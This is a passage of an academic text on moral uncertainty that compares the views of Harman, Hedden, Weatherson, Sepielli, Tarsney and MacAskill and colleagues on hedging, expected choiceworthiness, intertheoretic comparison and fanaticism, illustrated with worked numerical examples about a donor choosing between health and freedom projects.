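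### Three senses of "should"

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden distinguishes three senses of "should". What people *objectively* should do depends only on how things are. What they *subjectively* should do depends on their beliefs about the facts but not their beliefs about morality. What they *super-subjectively* should do depends on both kinds of belief.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives an example in which each sense gives a different answer. John's teenage daughter wants to take the morning-after pill. He has two pills and believes that A is an aspirin and B is the morning-after pill, but he has them mixed up. He is also sure that giving her the morning-after pill would be wrong. Suppose he is mistaken and ought to help her. Objectively, he should give her A. Subjectively, he should give her B, which he believes is the pill she wants. Super-subjectively,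 he should give her neither.

The subjective and super-subjective answers can also differ in the donor's case. Suppose the true value of w is 4 but the donor is confident that it is 2. The malaria project is worth 50 either way, while the labour project is worth 60 at the true value of w and 40 at the donor's estimate. So the donor should subjectively choose the labour project but super-subjectively choose the malaria project.

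Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, treat the super-subjective sense as the most relevant for a morally uncertain person, who would prefer to know the objective answer but can't find it. Harman and Hedden doubt that this sense matters at all.

### Harman's argument from blame

Moral caution can seem sensible for the same reason as fire insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Harman tests this idea with the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, Bob has credence 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. His factual beliefs haven't changed, and he knows that women are not inherently worse drivers. If the wrong would be grave enough, moral caution requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should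 teach her anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

Her general argument has two premises:

1. If people's moral uncertainty affects what they should do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view is blameless for acting on it.
2. Such a person is not blameless.

It follows that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what people should do.

The first premise relies on certainty being the extreme case of credence. If people should act on their moral credences, then someone with credence 1 in a false moral view should do what that view requires. Harman adds that people are blameworthy for an act only if, given their whole state of mind, they should not have done it. For example, Anne gives her dying husband a drink that she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. She does what she should do given her beliefs, so she isn't to blame. Someone certain of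 a false moral view would have the same excuse.

For the second premise, Harman describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. She thinks he clearly deserves blame. Unlike Anne, who doesn't know she is poisoning anyone, Max knows he is killing innocent people. One could reply that Max is to blame only for forming such beliefs, since he can't have thought about them properly. Harman answers that this understates his guilt for the killings, and that people can think a reasonable amount about ethics, take opposing arguments seriously and still get it badly wrong. On her account, people deserve blame when they act wrongly because they don't care enough about what actually matters.

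She calls her alternative "Actualism", the view that people should act as the true morality directs, given their factual beliefs. On this view, a slaveholder with credence 0.1 that beating his slaves is gravely wrong should stop because of what he knows he is doing to them, not because of that credence.

The first premise is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that a rule for acting under uncertainty also settles who is to blame. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli separates guidance from blame and is mainly interested in guidance. He agrees that a Nazi's confidence in his moral view is no excuse. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, likewise makes claims only about what is rational, not about blame. Someone who separates the two can hold that Max's killings fit his convictions and that he is still to blame for them.

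Harman allows that there may be a sense of "should" in which people should follow their moral credences, but she thinks it is uninteresting. She compares this to the case of Nora, who knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old but also knows that Tom denies it. If Nora were guided only by what Tom says, she should believe Tom, but nobody needs to know that. The comparison doesn't seem to fit the donor, because Nora would be ignoring better evidence that she already has, while the donor is trying to act sensibly without knowing the true value of w.

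Bob's case is harder to answer. A defender of moral caution can say that Bob's credence should be much lower than 0.1, and that only well-grounded credences should guide him. Harman replies that people might be justified in believing a false moral view because of what others have told them, yet still deserve blame for acting on it. That reply again depends on the link between guidance and blame. But even if guidance is separate from blame, a rule that could require Bob to break his promise is not obviously good guidance.

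### Whether hedging requires a bad motive

Hedging here means letting one's choice reflect the possibility that one's moral view is wrong. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) thinks people who hedge have an unattractive motive. He compares Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic, with Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu and is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible. He thinks Carla would act wrongly by using the bottle, but Martha may eat the steak if eating meat is in fact permissible.

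Weatherson compares Martha to Bruce, who is nearly certain that only health, happiness and friendship make his life go better, but slightly suspects that "higher" pleasures such as art count for more. Bruce would enjoy an evening of video games with friends more than a visit to a gallery, where he wouldn't learn anything new. He could go only out of a desire for his own welfare, whatever that turns out to be, and Weatherson finds this perverse. Similarly, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she could refuse the steak only out of a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Michael Smith called such a motive a fetish, because good people care about things like honesty, justice and their children's welfare, and not just about doing the right thing.

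Weatherson also argues against a simple rule of caution, that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this rule, knows what she believes, and is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible. She can deduce from the rule that eating meat would be wrong for her, so she can't coherently remain nearly sure that it is permissible. The rule therefore excludes the uncertainty it was supposed to handle. Sepielli's *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016) also rejects such rules, because a sensible choice depends on how wrong an act might be, not only on whether it might be wrong.

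Sepielli nevertheless defends hedging. Someone with credence 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering itself, though less strongly than someone who is certain. People can also be certain that something matters without knowing how much. Members of a medical review board may be unsure how to weigh patients' autonomy against their wellbeing, but they still care about both, and not just about making the right decision.

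The donor is in the same position with freedom and health. Weatherson allows that people reflect in order to reconcile their conflicting values, and that it isn't fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or amount to free-riding. So his charge of fetishism has little force against doubt about w.

The objection has more force when the donor can't name what the score leaves out. Suppose they keep back £2,000 in case they later discover a value they have overlooked. They can't care about that value directly, since they don't know what it is. Their motive has to be something like a desire to do what is valuable, whatever that turns out to be.

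Sepielli's other replies still apply here. Smith criticised people who care *only* about rightness, but someone can usually care about more concrete things and fall back on rightness when uncertain. The alternative is to act without any guidance about one's uncertainty, which Sepielli calls a "leap of faith" and considers no better a motive. A bad motive also doesn't show that a rule is false, since an advisable act is still advisable if the person would do it for a poor reason. *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* accepts that acts have moral worth only if they respond to moral reasons, but argues that hedging can be such a response in non-ideal conditions. Keeping back the £2,000 may be a mistake for other reasons, but it doesn't seem perverse in someone whose score has left out important things before.

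### Whether a super-subjective "should" has any use

Hedden asks why anyone would want a super-subjective "should". Philosophers have three reasons for wanting a subjective "should": people often can't know the relevant facts, they need guidance they can use, and ignorance of the facts usually excuses them. He tentatively suggests that none of these reasons carries over to moral uncertainty.

If people can know basic moral truths a priori, by thinking alone, nothing in principle prevents anyone from finding them. People who want guidance can think more, and they already have ordinary reasons to do so. That leaves only guidance about hedging, which Hedden also considers fetishistic. Finally, moral ignorance may not excuse people. Even if it does, Hedden points out that people can be excused for an act without there being any special sense in which they should have done it, as when a brutal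 upbringing partly excuses a man's violence.

His point about excuses is convincing, and it is another reason to treat blame and guidance separately. His point about access is weaker, because people who could know something in principle may still be unable to work it out when they have to decide. A builder could calculate how much weight a beam can bear by thinking alone, but one who has no time to finish the calculation should still leave a margin for error. The donor likewise has to choose a project before working out w, if they ever can.

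Hedden's view may not apply to the donor. If w depends on what the donor would value after reflection, then doubt about w is doubt about a psychological fact. What the donor subjectively should do already depends on such doubts, just as what Carla subjectively should do depends on her doubt about the bottle. The same is true if the score approximates the donor's present values. Harman and Hedden do not discuss this consequence, but it seems to follow from how they separate factual from moral beliefs. Their objections would then apply mainly to people who think their values approximate an independent moral truth.

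Hedden also argues that we have no principled way to compare how much is at stake under different moral theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important difference between moral and factual uncertainty, since a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars. This difficulty is less of a problem for the donor, who measures both projects in the same unit.

### Tarsney's argument from coherence

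Tarsney also has a positive argument that moral beliefs are relevant. It relies on the enkratic principle, which in its simplest form holds that if people believe they ought to do something, rationality requires them to intend to do it. His example is Simon, who believes fasting in the desert would be best but endless partying in the city would best satisfy his desires. Tarsney thinks fasting fits Simon's state of mind better, because Simon could justify it to himself but would have to regard partying as a mistake. Someone who thinks rationality consists in satisfying one's desires will disagree.

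Tarsney extends the argument from belief to doubt by appealing to cases like Jill's choice of drugs, where almost everyone agrees that factual uncertainty matters. He argues that the case for taking moral uncertainty into account is closely parallel, so people who reject it need to explain the difference. He concludes only that a justified partial belief that one is morally required to do something provides some reason to do it, and that the reason is stronger when one's credence is higher. This doesn't yet imply that the stakes matter too.

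Harman gives a counterexample from outside ethics, in which Mary believes that a bad way of reasoning is good. Her belief doesn't make the reasoning good, and she shouldn't accept its conclusions. But Mary's belief is false and she should give it up, while the donor may be right to be unsure about w.

The coherence argument works differently when someone knows that their theory is only approximate. If Alice is nearly certain of one of her theories, her doubts give her a small reason to depart from it. The donor, however, doesn't believe the health score. If they think the labour project is probably better once freedom counts, following the score in that choice would be incoherent.

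### The regress

Someone who accepts that moral uncertainty matters needs a rule for handling it, but they can be uncertain about that rule too. Weatherson illustrates this with an agent who divides her credence among three moral theories. Option A is right, but she thinks it is horrible and considers only B, C and D. In the table, a negative value means the theory forbids the option.

| Option | Theory X (credence 0.5) | Theory Y (credence 0.1) | Theory Z (credence 0.4) | Chance that it is permissible | Expected value |
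|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D's expected value as −2, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

Ted Lockhart's rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Sepielli's is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is D. If the agent can't decide between these rules, she might avoid any option that either one ranks last. This excludes B and D, so she chooses C. But she could also doubt this compromise, and would then need another rule. Weatherson concludes that under every theory, people are eventually judged by a standard they might sincerely reject. He would prefer a standard about what is genuinely valuable to one about how to resolve uncertainty.

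If the rule were meant only to settle blame, no regress would arise, since people's blameworthiness needn't depend on whether they accept the rule. The regress can arise when the rule is meant to guide people, but Sepielli replies that this problem isn't specific to moral uncertainty. People also disagree about how cautious to be when they don't know the facts, so a rule for factual risk can lead to the same regress.

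Sepielli then separates two difficulties, one of which is that rules at different levels can conflict. He accepts this, but argues that the conflict never appears from the agent's own point of view. If she is certain of a rule at one level, she can act on it, and if she isn't, she has to look to the next level. This explains how she can deliberate, but it leaves several answers to what it is rational for her to do.

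The other difficulty is that she may never reach a rule she fully accepts. Sepielli thinks rules at higher levels are likely to converge on the same act, or at least rule some acts out. When they don't, she may have to act without a rule she fully accepts.

Tarsney tries to stop the regress with a principle that applies to people whether or not they believe it. He agrees with Weatherson that some such principle must exist, but thinks it is a principle of rationality (a suitable version of the enkratic principle) rather than a moral theory.

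Convergence is particularly useful to the donor, who may think that rules for handling uncertainty are also rough approximations. The donor might never find a rule they fully believe, but the rules could still agree. Suppose the donor has credence 0.3 that w is 2, 0.4 that it is 4 and 0.3 that it is 6. The labour project then has a 0.7 chance of being better than the malaria project, and its expected value is 60, compared with 50 for the malaria project. The labour project is therefore favoured both by the rule of choosing the project most likely to be better and by the rule of choosing the one with the higher expected value, so the donor doesn't need to decide between these rules.

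If the donor instead has credence 0.55 that w is 2 and 0.45 that it is 6, the malaria project is more likely to be better, but the labour project has the higher expected value, at 58. The donor must then choose between the rules, and may have no further rule for doing so. A homeowner who is unsure how cautious to be about fire has the same problem, but that is no reason to ignore the risk when deciding whether to buy insurance.

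## Weighing moral theories by credence and stakes

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the moral theory in which one has the most credence. It allows Alice to go out for her meal, because she thinks it more likely than not that keeping her £20 is fine. She doesn't have to put a number on how wrong anything is or compare the stakes across theories. Edward Gracely recommended the rule because he thought such comparisons were meaningless.

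### Two faults in following a favourite theory

My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. Suppose someone could seriously harm many people to spare another group a slightly greater harm. They have credence 0.51 that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make holding back a small mistake, and credence 0.49 that doing harm is much worse, which would make going ahead a grave wrong. The rule requires them to go ahead, which MacAskill and colleagues call reckless.

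Sometimes the sensible option isn't the best one under any of the theories being weighed. Suppose Susan is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. A third is slightly wrong either way. She should probably choose the third, although she is certain that it is wrong, because each of the others has an even chance of being extremely wrong. She would never choose it if she always took the best option under one of her theories.

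The verdict also depends on how one divides up theories. Sophie could kill one person to save ten. She has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Utilitarianism is her favourite theory, so she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, both of which favour killing, and gives each of them 0.3. Her credence that killing is right is still 0.6, but her favourite theory is now the one that forbids it, so she should not kill.

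Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, propose counting two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. This gives a definite way to count theories, but it leaves most people with very little credence in their favourite. Tracy, for example, is almost sure that benefits to the worse off matter more, but not how much more, so she has credence 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Her favourite theory is then utilitarianism, in which she has credence 0.02, and My Favourite Theory requires her to follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism disagree with it.

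People with approximate values are especially vulnerable to this fault. The donor had credence 0.3 that w is 2, 0.4 that it is 4 and 0.3 that it is 6. The favourite is 4, which supports the labour project. If the donor splits 4 into 3.9 and 4.1, with credence 0.2 in each, 2 and 6 become joint favourites, and they support different projects.

Lockhart's rule of choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, because splitting a theory doesn't change that likelihood. But the rule still doesn't take stakes into account.

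### Averaging over theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes account of both credence and stakes. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …,

where C(T₁) is one's credence in theory T₁, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory, and the sum runs over every theory in which one has some credence.

Suppose Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He would get 10 units of pleasure from the fish and 5 from the tofu. He has credence 0.25 in theory T₁, on which a unit of human pleasure is worth ten times a unit of fish pleasure, and 0.75 in theory T₂, on which fish don't count at all. The fish curry causes 1,000 units of fish suffering. On T₁ that suffering counts as −100, and Devon's pleasure brings the total to −90.

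| | T₁ (credence 0.25) | T₂ (credence 0.75) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish curry | −90 | 10 | −15 |
| Tofu curry | 5 | 5 | 5 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the fish. Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the tofu, because Devon would lose only 5 units by choosing it if T₂ is true but would gain 95 if T₁ is true. It would recommend the fish only if his credence in T₁ were below 0.05.

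MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with factual uncertainty, where averaging in this way is the standard method. People can be uncertain about biology, history or arithmetic, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own decision theory, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for ethics.

It makes sense to assign a credence to a moral theory even though, unlike the outcome of a coin toss, it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The claim that the thousandth decimal digit of π is 7 is also necessarily true or necessarily false, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

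People may also be unable to tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Suppose someone is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might need a lot of effort to find out which one she had before ordering lunch, which seems absurd.

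The analogy is persuasive to anyone who accepts that moral doubt should affect choices at all, which Harman, Hedden and Weatherson deny. But it supports treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, not averaging in particular. If it is permissible to be especially risk-averse when unsure of the facts, the analogy implies that it is also permissible when unsure about ethics, as MacAskill and colleagues accept.

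The rule may also demand too much. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. Alice does nothing wrong by buying bed nets whether or not he is right, but she may do wrong by buying the meal. Even a tiny credence in Singer's view therefore seems enough to require her to buy the nets. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she should also have some credence that the meal is the better choice all things considered, because she would enjoy it and might have no duty to give. Her decision then depends on the credences and the stakes. If she has credence 0.4 that buying the meal is seriously wrong, and would lose only a pleasant evening by skipping it, she should probably still buy the nets.

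### When theories have no common unit

The average makes sense only if all the theories use the same unit. Devon's theories do, because both count his pleasure in the same way. Many theories have no common unit. Utilitarianism favours killing one person to save fifty and a theory of rights forbids it, but it is hard to say under which theory more is at stake.

The difficulty is that a theory may determine that one difference in choiceworthiness is twice as large as another, but it doesn't determine the unit or the zero point, just as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten leaves the theory unchanged but changes the average across theories. An example based on figures from MacAskill and colleagues, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, shows this.

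| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average | Average with Theory 2 divided by 10 | Average with Theory 2 divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 9 | 4.95 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

Each of the three options wins on one of the scales, although neither theory has changed. But the compromise, B, wins over a wide range, whenever we divide Theory 2's scores by anything between about 1.1 and 90.

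Using something that two theories agree on as the common unit doesn't always give a consistent exchange rate between them. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both women are 16, saving one of them is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If both are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals about 17 utilitarian ones, even though both still agree that saving two is twice as good as saving one.

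### Giving theories an equal say

If there is no fact about how two theories compare, a person might at least avoid favouring one of them by accident. Lockhart proposed rescaling each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for all theories. Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could equalise some other feature of the scores instead.

MacAskill and colleagues think one feature, the variance, is not arbitrary. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To normalise theories by variance, one divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and then maximises expected choiceworthiness as usual.

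An invented example shows how this differs from Lockhart's method. Theory X scores every option either 0 or 10, while Theory Y spreads its scores from 0 to 10. Lockhart's method doesn't change either set, since both already cover the full range. But the standard deviation is 5 for X and about 3.6 for Y.

| Option | Theory X (credence 0.4) | Theory Y (credence 0.6) | Average with equal ranges | Average with equal variances |
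|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.47 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.66 |
| S | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

Option P wins if the theories are scaled to have equal ranges, and option R wins if they are scaled to have equal variances. With equal ranges, theory X has more influence than its credence warrants, because its scores for P and R differ by 10, the full range.

The effect can be extreme. Suppose someone has credence 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. So she mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and the same would hold if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

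There are also two general arguments for normalising by variance. The first is that a theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. For a fixed set of options, this distance, defined as in ordinary geometry, is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. If nobody knows yet how credence will be divided among theories, normalising by variance ensures that a tiny increase in credence in any theory improves the expected result, as that theory measures it, by the same amount.

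These arguments show what an equal say would be, but not that theories should have one. Sepielli points out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If little really is at stake according to a theory, equalising the variances exaggerates its importance. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and recommend the method only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. Someone who isn't sure whether there is such a fact still has to decide whether to equalise the variances.

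### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories may rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method in which each theory is a voter, and its vote is weighted by one's credence in the theory.

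Their example is Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely. She has credence in three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common sense | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
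| Deontology (a morality of duties) | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory requires Julia to convict an innocent man. Under the Borda Rule, each option gains a point from a theory for every option the theory ranks below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it, with points weighted by Julia's credence in the theory. The retrial scores 0.34 × 2 = 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.6, so she should order the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

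Election theorists often prefer methods that choose whichever option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because they can respond perversely to new evidence. When someone becomes more confident in a theory, the method may switch to an option that the theory ranks below the previous choice, which never happens under the Borda Rule.

The Borda rule has a different weakness: adding a pointless option can change the result. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B and 0.4 in one that ranks B above A. With only these two options, A wins. Now add B*, a slightly worse version of B that both theories rank just below it. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and these scores are weighted by credence. A's total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, while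 B's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so B wins. Normalizing theories by variance has the same problem, since variance also depends on which options are on the list. MacAskill and colleagues suggest giving each option a size, so that near-duplicates share the influence of a single option, but someone then has to decide how big each option is.

### Comparing theories by what they have in common

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for a common unit in what theories are about, and not in the pattern of their scores. Clara is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in the theory that only pleasure counts. On her other theory beauty counts as well, and she can define a unit of beauty as the amount worth one unit of pleasure. As long as the theories agree on why pleasure matters and how much, the expected value of an option is

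units of pleasure + (1 − p) × units of beauty.

The donor, who measures everything in healthy years, can likewise average over values of w without normalising anything.

The comparison could still fail if the hypotheses rest on different views of what value is. In Tarsney's example, Clara believes that only pleasure matters if moral realism is true, but that pleasure and beauty both matter if morality is just what people happen to care about. She has no obvious reason to think a unit of pleasure is worth the same in both cases. The donor would face this problem if they thought freedom had independent value on only one account of what their values approximate.

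Sometimes the overlap between theories gives only a rough comparison. Simone divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some level of wellbeing twice the weight of people above it. It is unclear whether the second theory gives more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does or less weight to the well off. Tarsney suggests that it must give the badly off somewhere between one and two times the weight that utilitarianism gives them.

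That can be enough to act on. Suppose Simone can give 10 units of wellbeing to people below the level or some larger number to people above it. If the larger number is less than about 13.3, she should help the badly off whatever r is, and if it is more than 15, she should help the others. The exact value of r matters only when the number falls between those figures.

A person's reasons for changing their mind can also fix the scale. Someone who used to care more about family than about strangers might come to think that everyone counts equally. This could mean raising strangers to the level of family or lowering family to the level of strangers. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the person should raise strangers if they came to see their special relationships as an accident, and lower family if they were just attracted by a simpler theory.

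Tarsney has no general solution for theories that have too little in common, but he suggests that people might average within each group of comparable theories and then follow the group they find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues object that this keeps one of the faults of My Favourite Theory, since someone whose theories fall into many small groups would have to follow the most credible group even if all the others opposed it. Tarsney's main conclusion doesn't depend on this suggestion. People can find some values incomparable, such as duties to family and to country, even when they have no doubts about which moral theory is true, yet nobody concludes that investors should stop calculating expected returns. Likewise, difficulty comparing some theories is no reason to stop comparing the rest.

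### Imprecise choiceworthiness

Methods for moral theories that assign numbers to options are hard to combine with methods for theories that only rank them. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr argues that voting discards information from the theories that assign numbers, and that turning ranks into points adds information that the ranking theories don't contain.

Carr doubts that any credible moral theory only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving it $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than either donation while the donations are nearly equal. Carr thinks it may never be rational to have any credence in such a theory. More plausibly, some theories assign imprecise numbers. Chile's latitude is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south. An option's choiceworthiness might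 also be a range, with no exact figure inside it for people to be uncertain about.

Imprecise choiceworthiness describes under-defined values better than credences do. Suppose reflection would leave the donor's w anywhere between 2 and 5, and no fact about the donor narrows the range further. Spreading credence over the range would treat one of the numbers as correct. If choiceworthiness is imprecise instead, the labour project is worth 40 to 70 and the malaria project 50, so neither is better. They aren't exactly equal either, since adding one healthy year to the malaria project wouldn't make it better than the labour project.

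As a result, the donor gets less guidance. Carr acknowledges that if a theory only ranked options, its ranges would have no limits, and a person with some credence in it could usually rule out an option only if it was no better than another on any theory and worse on at least one. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar problem for someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism but has a little credence in a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. If the numbers for that view can be anything, she can't say that saving a hundred lives is better than curing a stranger's headache. They avoid this by normalising each possible set of numbers by variance, which keeps the view's influence in proportion to her credence in it.

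### Fanaticism

A theory with very little credence can determine a choice if the stakes are high enough according to it. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 9.99 units, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of the lie is therefore minus infinity. But comparing options by expected choiceworthiness breaks down here, because Doug should also have a little credence that letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, which gives both options a score of minus infinity.

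Large finite stakes have much the same effect. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room contains one collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four people.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
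|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that favors going left. It would go left only if its credence in deontology were below about 0.0001.

MacAskill and colleagues reject both accepting such verdicts and insisting on zero credence in any theory that produces them. With zero credence in a theory, no evidence could change one's mind, even if every careful thinker came to accept the theory. They point out that factual uncertainty leads to the same problem, since there is some chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven, and they expect one solution to cover both cases. They also suggest that an absolute ban on lying may only rank options, in which case the Borda Rule would limit its influence. Doug could also be unsure which common scale to use for the two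 theories. On one scale, utilitarianism and the ban agree on how bad lying is but not on how good it is to save a life, so saving ten lives outweighs the lie under utilitarianism and counts for almost nothing under the ban. This scale seems the less natural one, but Doug needs only a little credence in it for lying to be the better option.

Szabo and colleagues change the averaging instead. They define a rule as fanatical at a level k if, whatever theories a person starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of k or less that dictate the ranking of options. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. They then propose two alternatives:

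- The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It is not fanatical at k or below, but it is above k.
- The *highest median* uses only the middle score for each option, weighted by credence. It is not fanatical at any level below one half.

Both methods send the robot to the left room. But they also make it less sensitive to stakes, and under the median, the other theories have no effect once one has more than half the credence. Devon has credence 0.75 in the theory on which fish don't count, so he buys the fish curry under the median, just as he did under My Favourite Theory. If he trims 10% at each end, both theories remain and he buys the tofu. Trimming 30% removes the theory on which fish matter. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming but don't say how much.

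### Credences that vary from option to option

The rules so far use one set of credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting the credences to the situation. For example, utilitarianism might deserve less weight when nobody has time to predict the consequences. Szabo and Modgil let the adjustment differ between options, and show that a person can then reject an option that is better according to every theory.

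In one example, a robot must choose between a left room full of scarce insulin and a right room with an unconscious patient. It has credence 0.6 in a theory that calculates consequences for every choice, and 0.4 in a mixed theory that applies a rule where it has one and otherwise calculates consequences. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under the first theory, and 4 and 3 under the second, so the left room ranks higher under both.

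The robot is bad at calculating, so it cuts the weight of any calculated score to a tenth. Both scores for the left room are calculated, so the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4 after they are rescaled to add up to 1. For the right room, the mixed theory's score comes from its rule to save lives, not from a calculation, so only the other theory loses weight. The rescaled weights are about 0.13 for the other theory and 0.87 for the mixed theory. The left room's average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right.

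Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, if the adjustments are flexible enough. They see it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a university can admit a higher proportion of women than men in each department and still admit a lower proportion overall, if more women apply to the departments that are hardest to enter. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the result is not a flaw.

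For a single person's moral uncertainty, though, it looks like one. Credence in a theory is credence that it is true, and a theory can't be true of one room and false of the other. With any single set of credences, the left room's weighted score is exactly 1 higher, because each theory scores it 1 higher. If the robot can't predict whether anyone will need the insulin, that doubt should lower the left room's score on both theories. The right room might then score higher on the mixed theory, and the theories would no longer agree. The donor should be careful too, since it is tempting to give a score less weight for projects that seem outside its domain.

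### Averaging with rough numbers

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires a list of theories, a credence in each, a score for each option under each theory, and a common scale. Someone with approximate values has only rough versions of these. MacAskill and colleagues say that their account does not depend on exact credences, and often the numbers can be quite wrong without changing the choice.

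Devon's case shows how to check. Let p be his credence that fish matter and x the number of units of fish suffering the curry causes. The expected choiceworthiness of the fish curry is 10 − p × x/10, so he should choose tofu if p × x is more than 50. He estimates that p is 0.25 and x is 1,000, so p × x is 250. Even if both estimates were twice as high as they should be, he should still choose tofu. He doesn't need to know either number precisely, but he should reconsider if he learns the curry causes only a tenth as much suffering as he thought.

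The method is much more sensitive to errors in small credences when the stakes are large. Suppose the donor is nearly certain that w is 2 but has credence 0.001 that one person's freedom is worth 10,000 healthy years. The expected value of w is then 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 12, and the method strongly favours the labour project. With credence 0.0001, the expected value is just under 3, and the method favours the malaria project. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence in such a claim is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

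Trimming 1% at each end would remove the extreme hypothesis in both cases and leave w at 2, so the donor would choose the malaria project. But the donor would then also ignore a hypothesis with credence 0.009, even though including it would put the expected value of w at about 92. To use the method, the donor has to decide how unlikely a hypothesis must be before they may disregard it, however much is at stake.

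## Bargaining between value systems inside one agent

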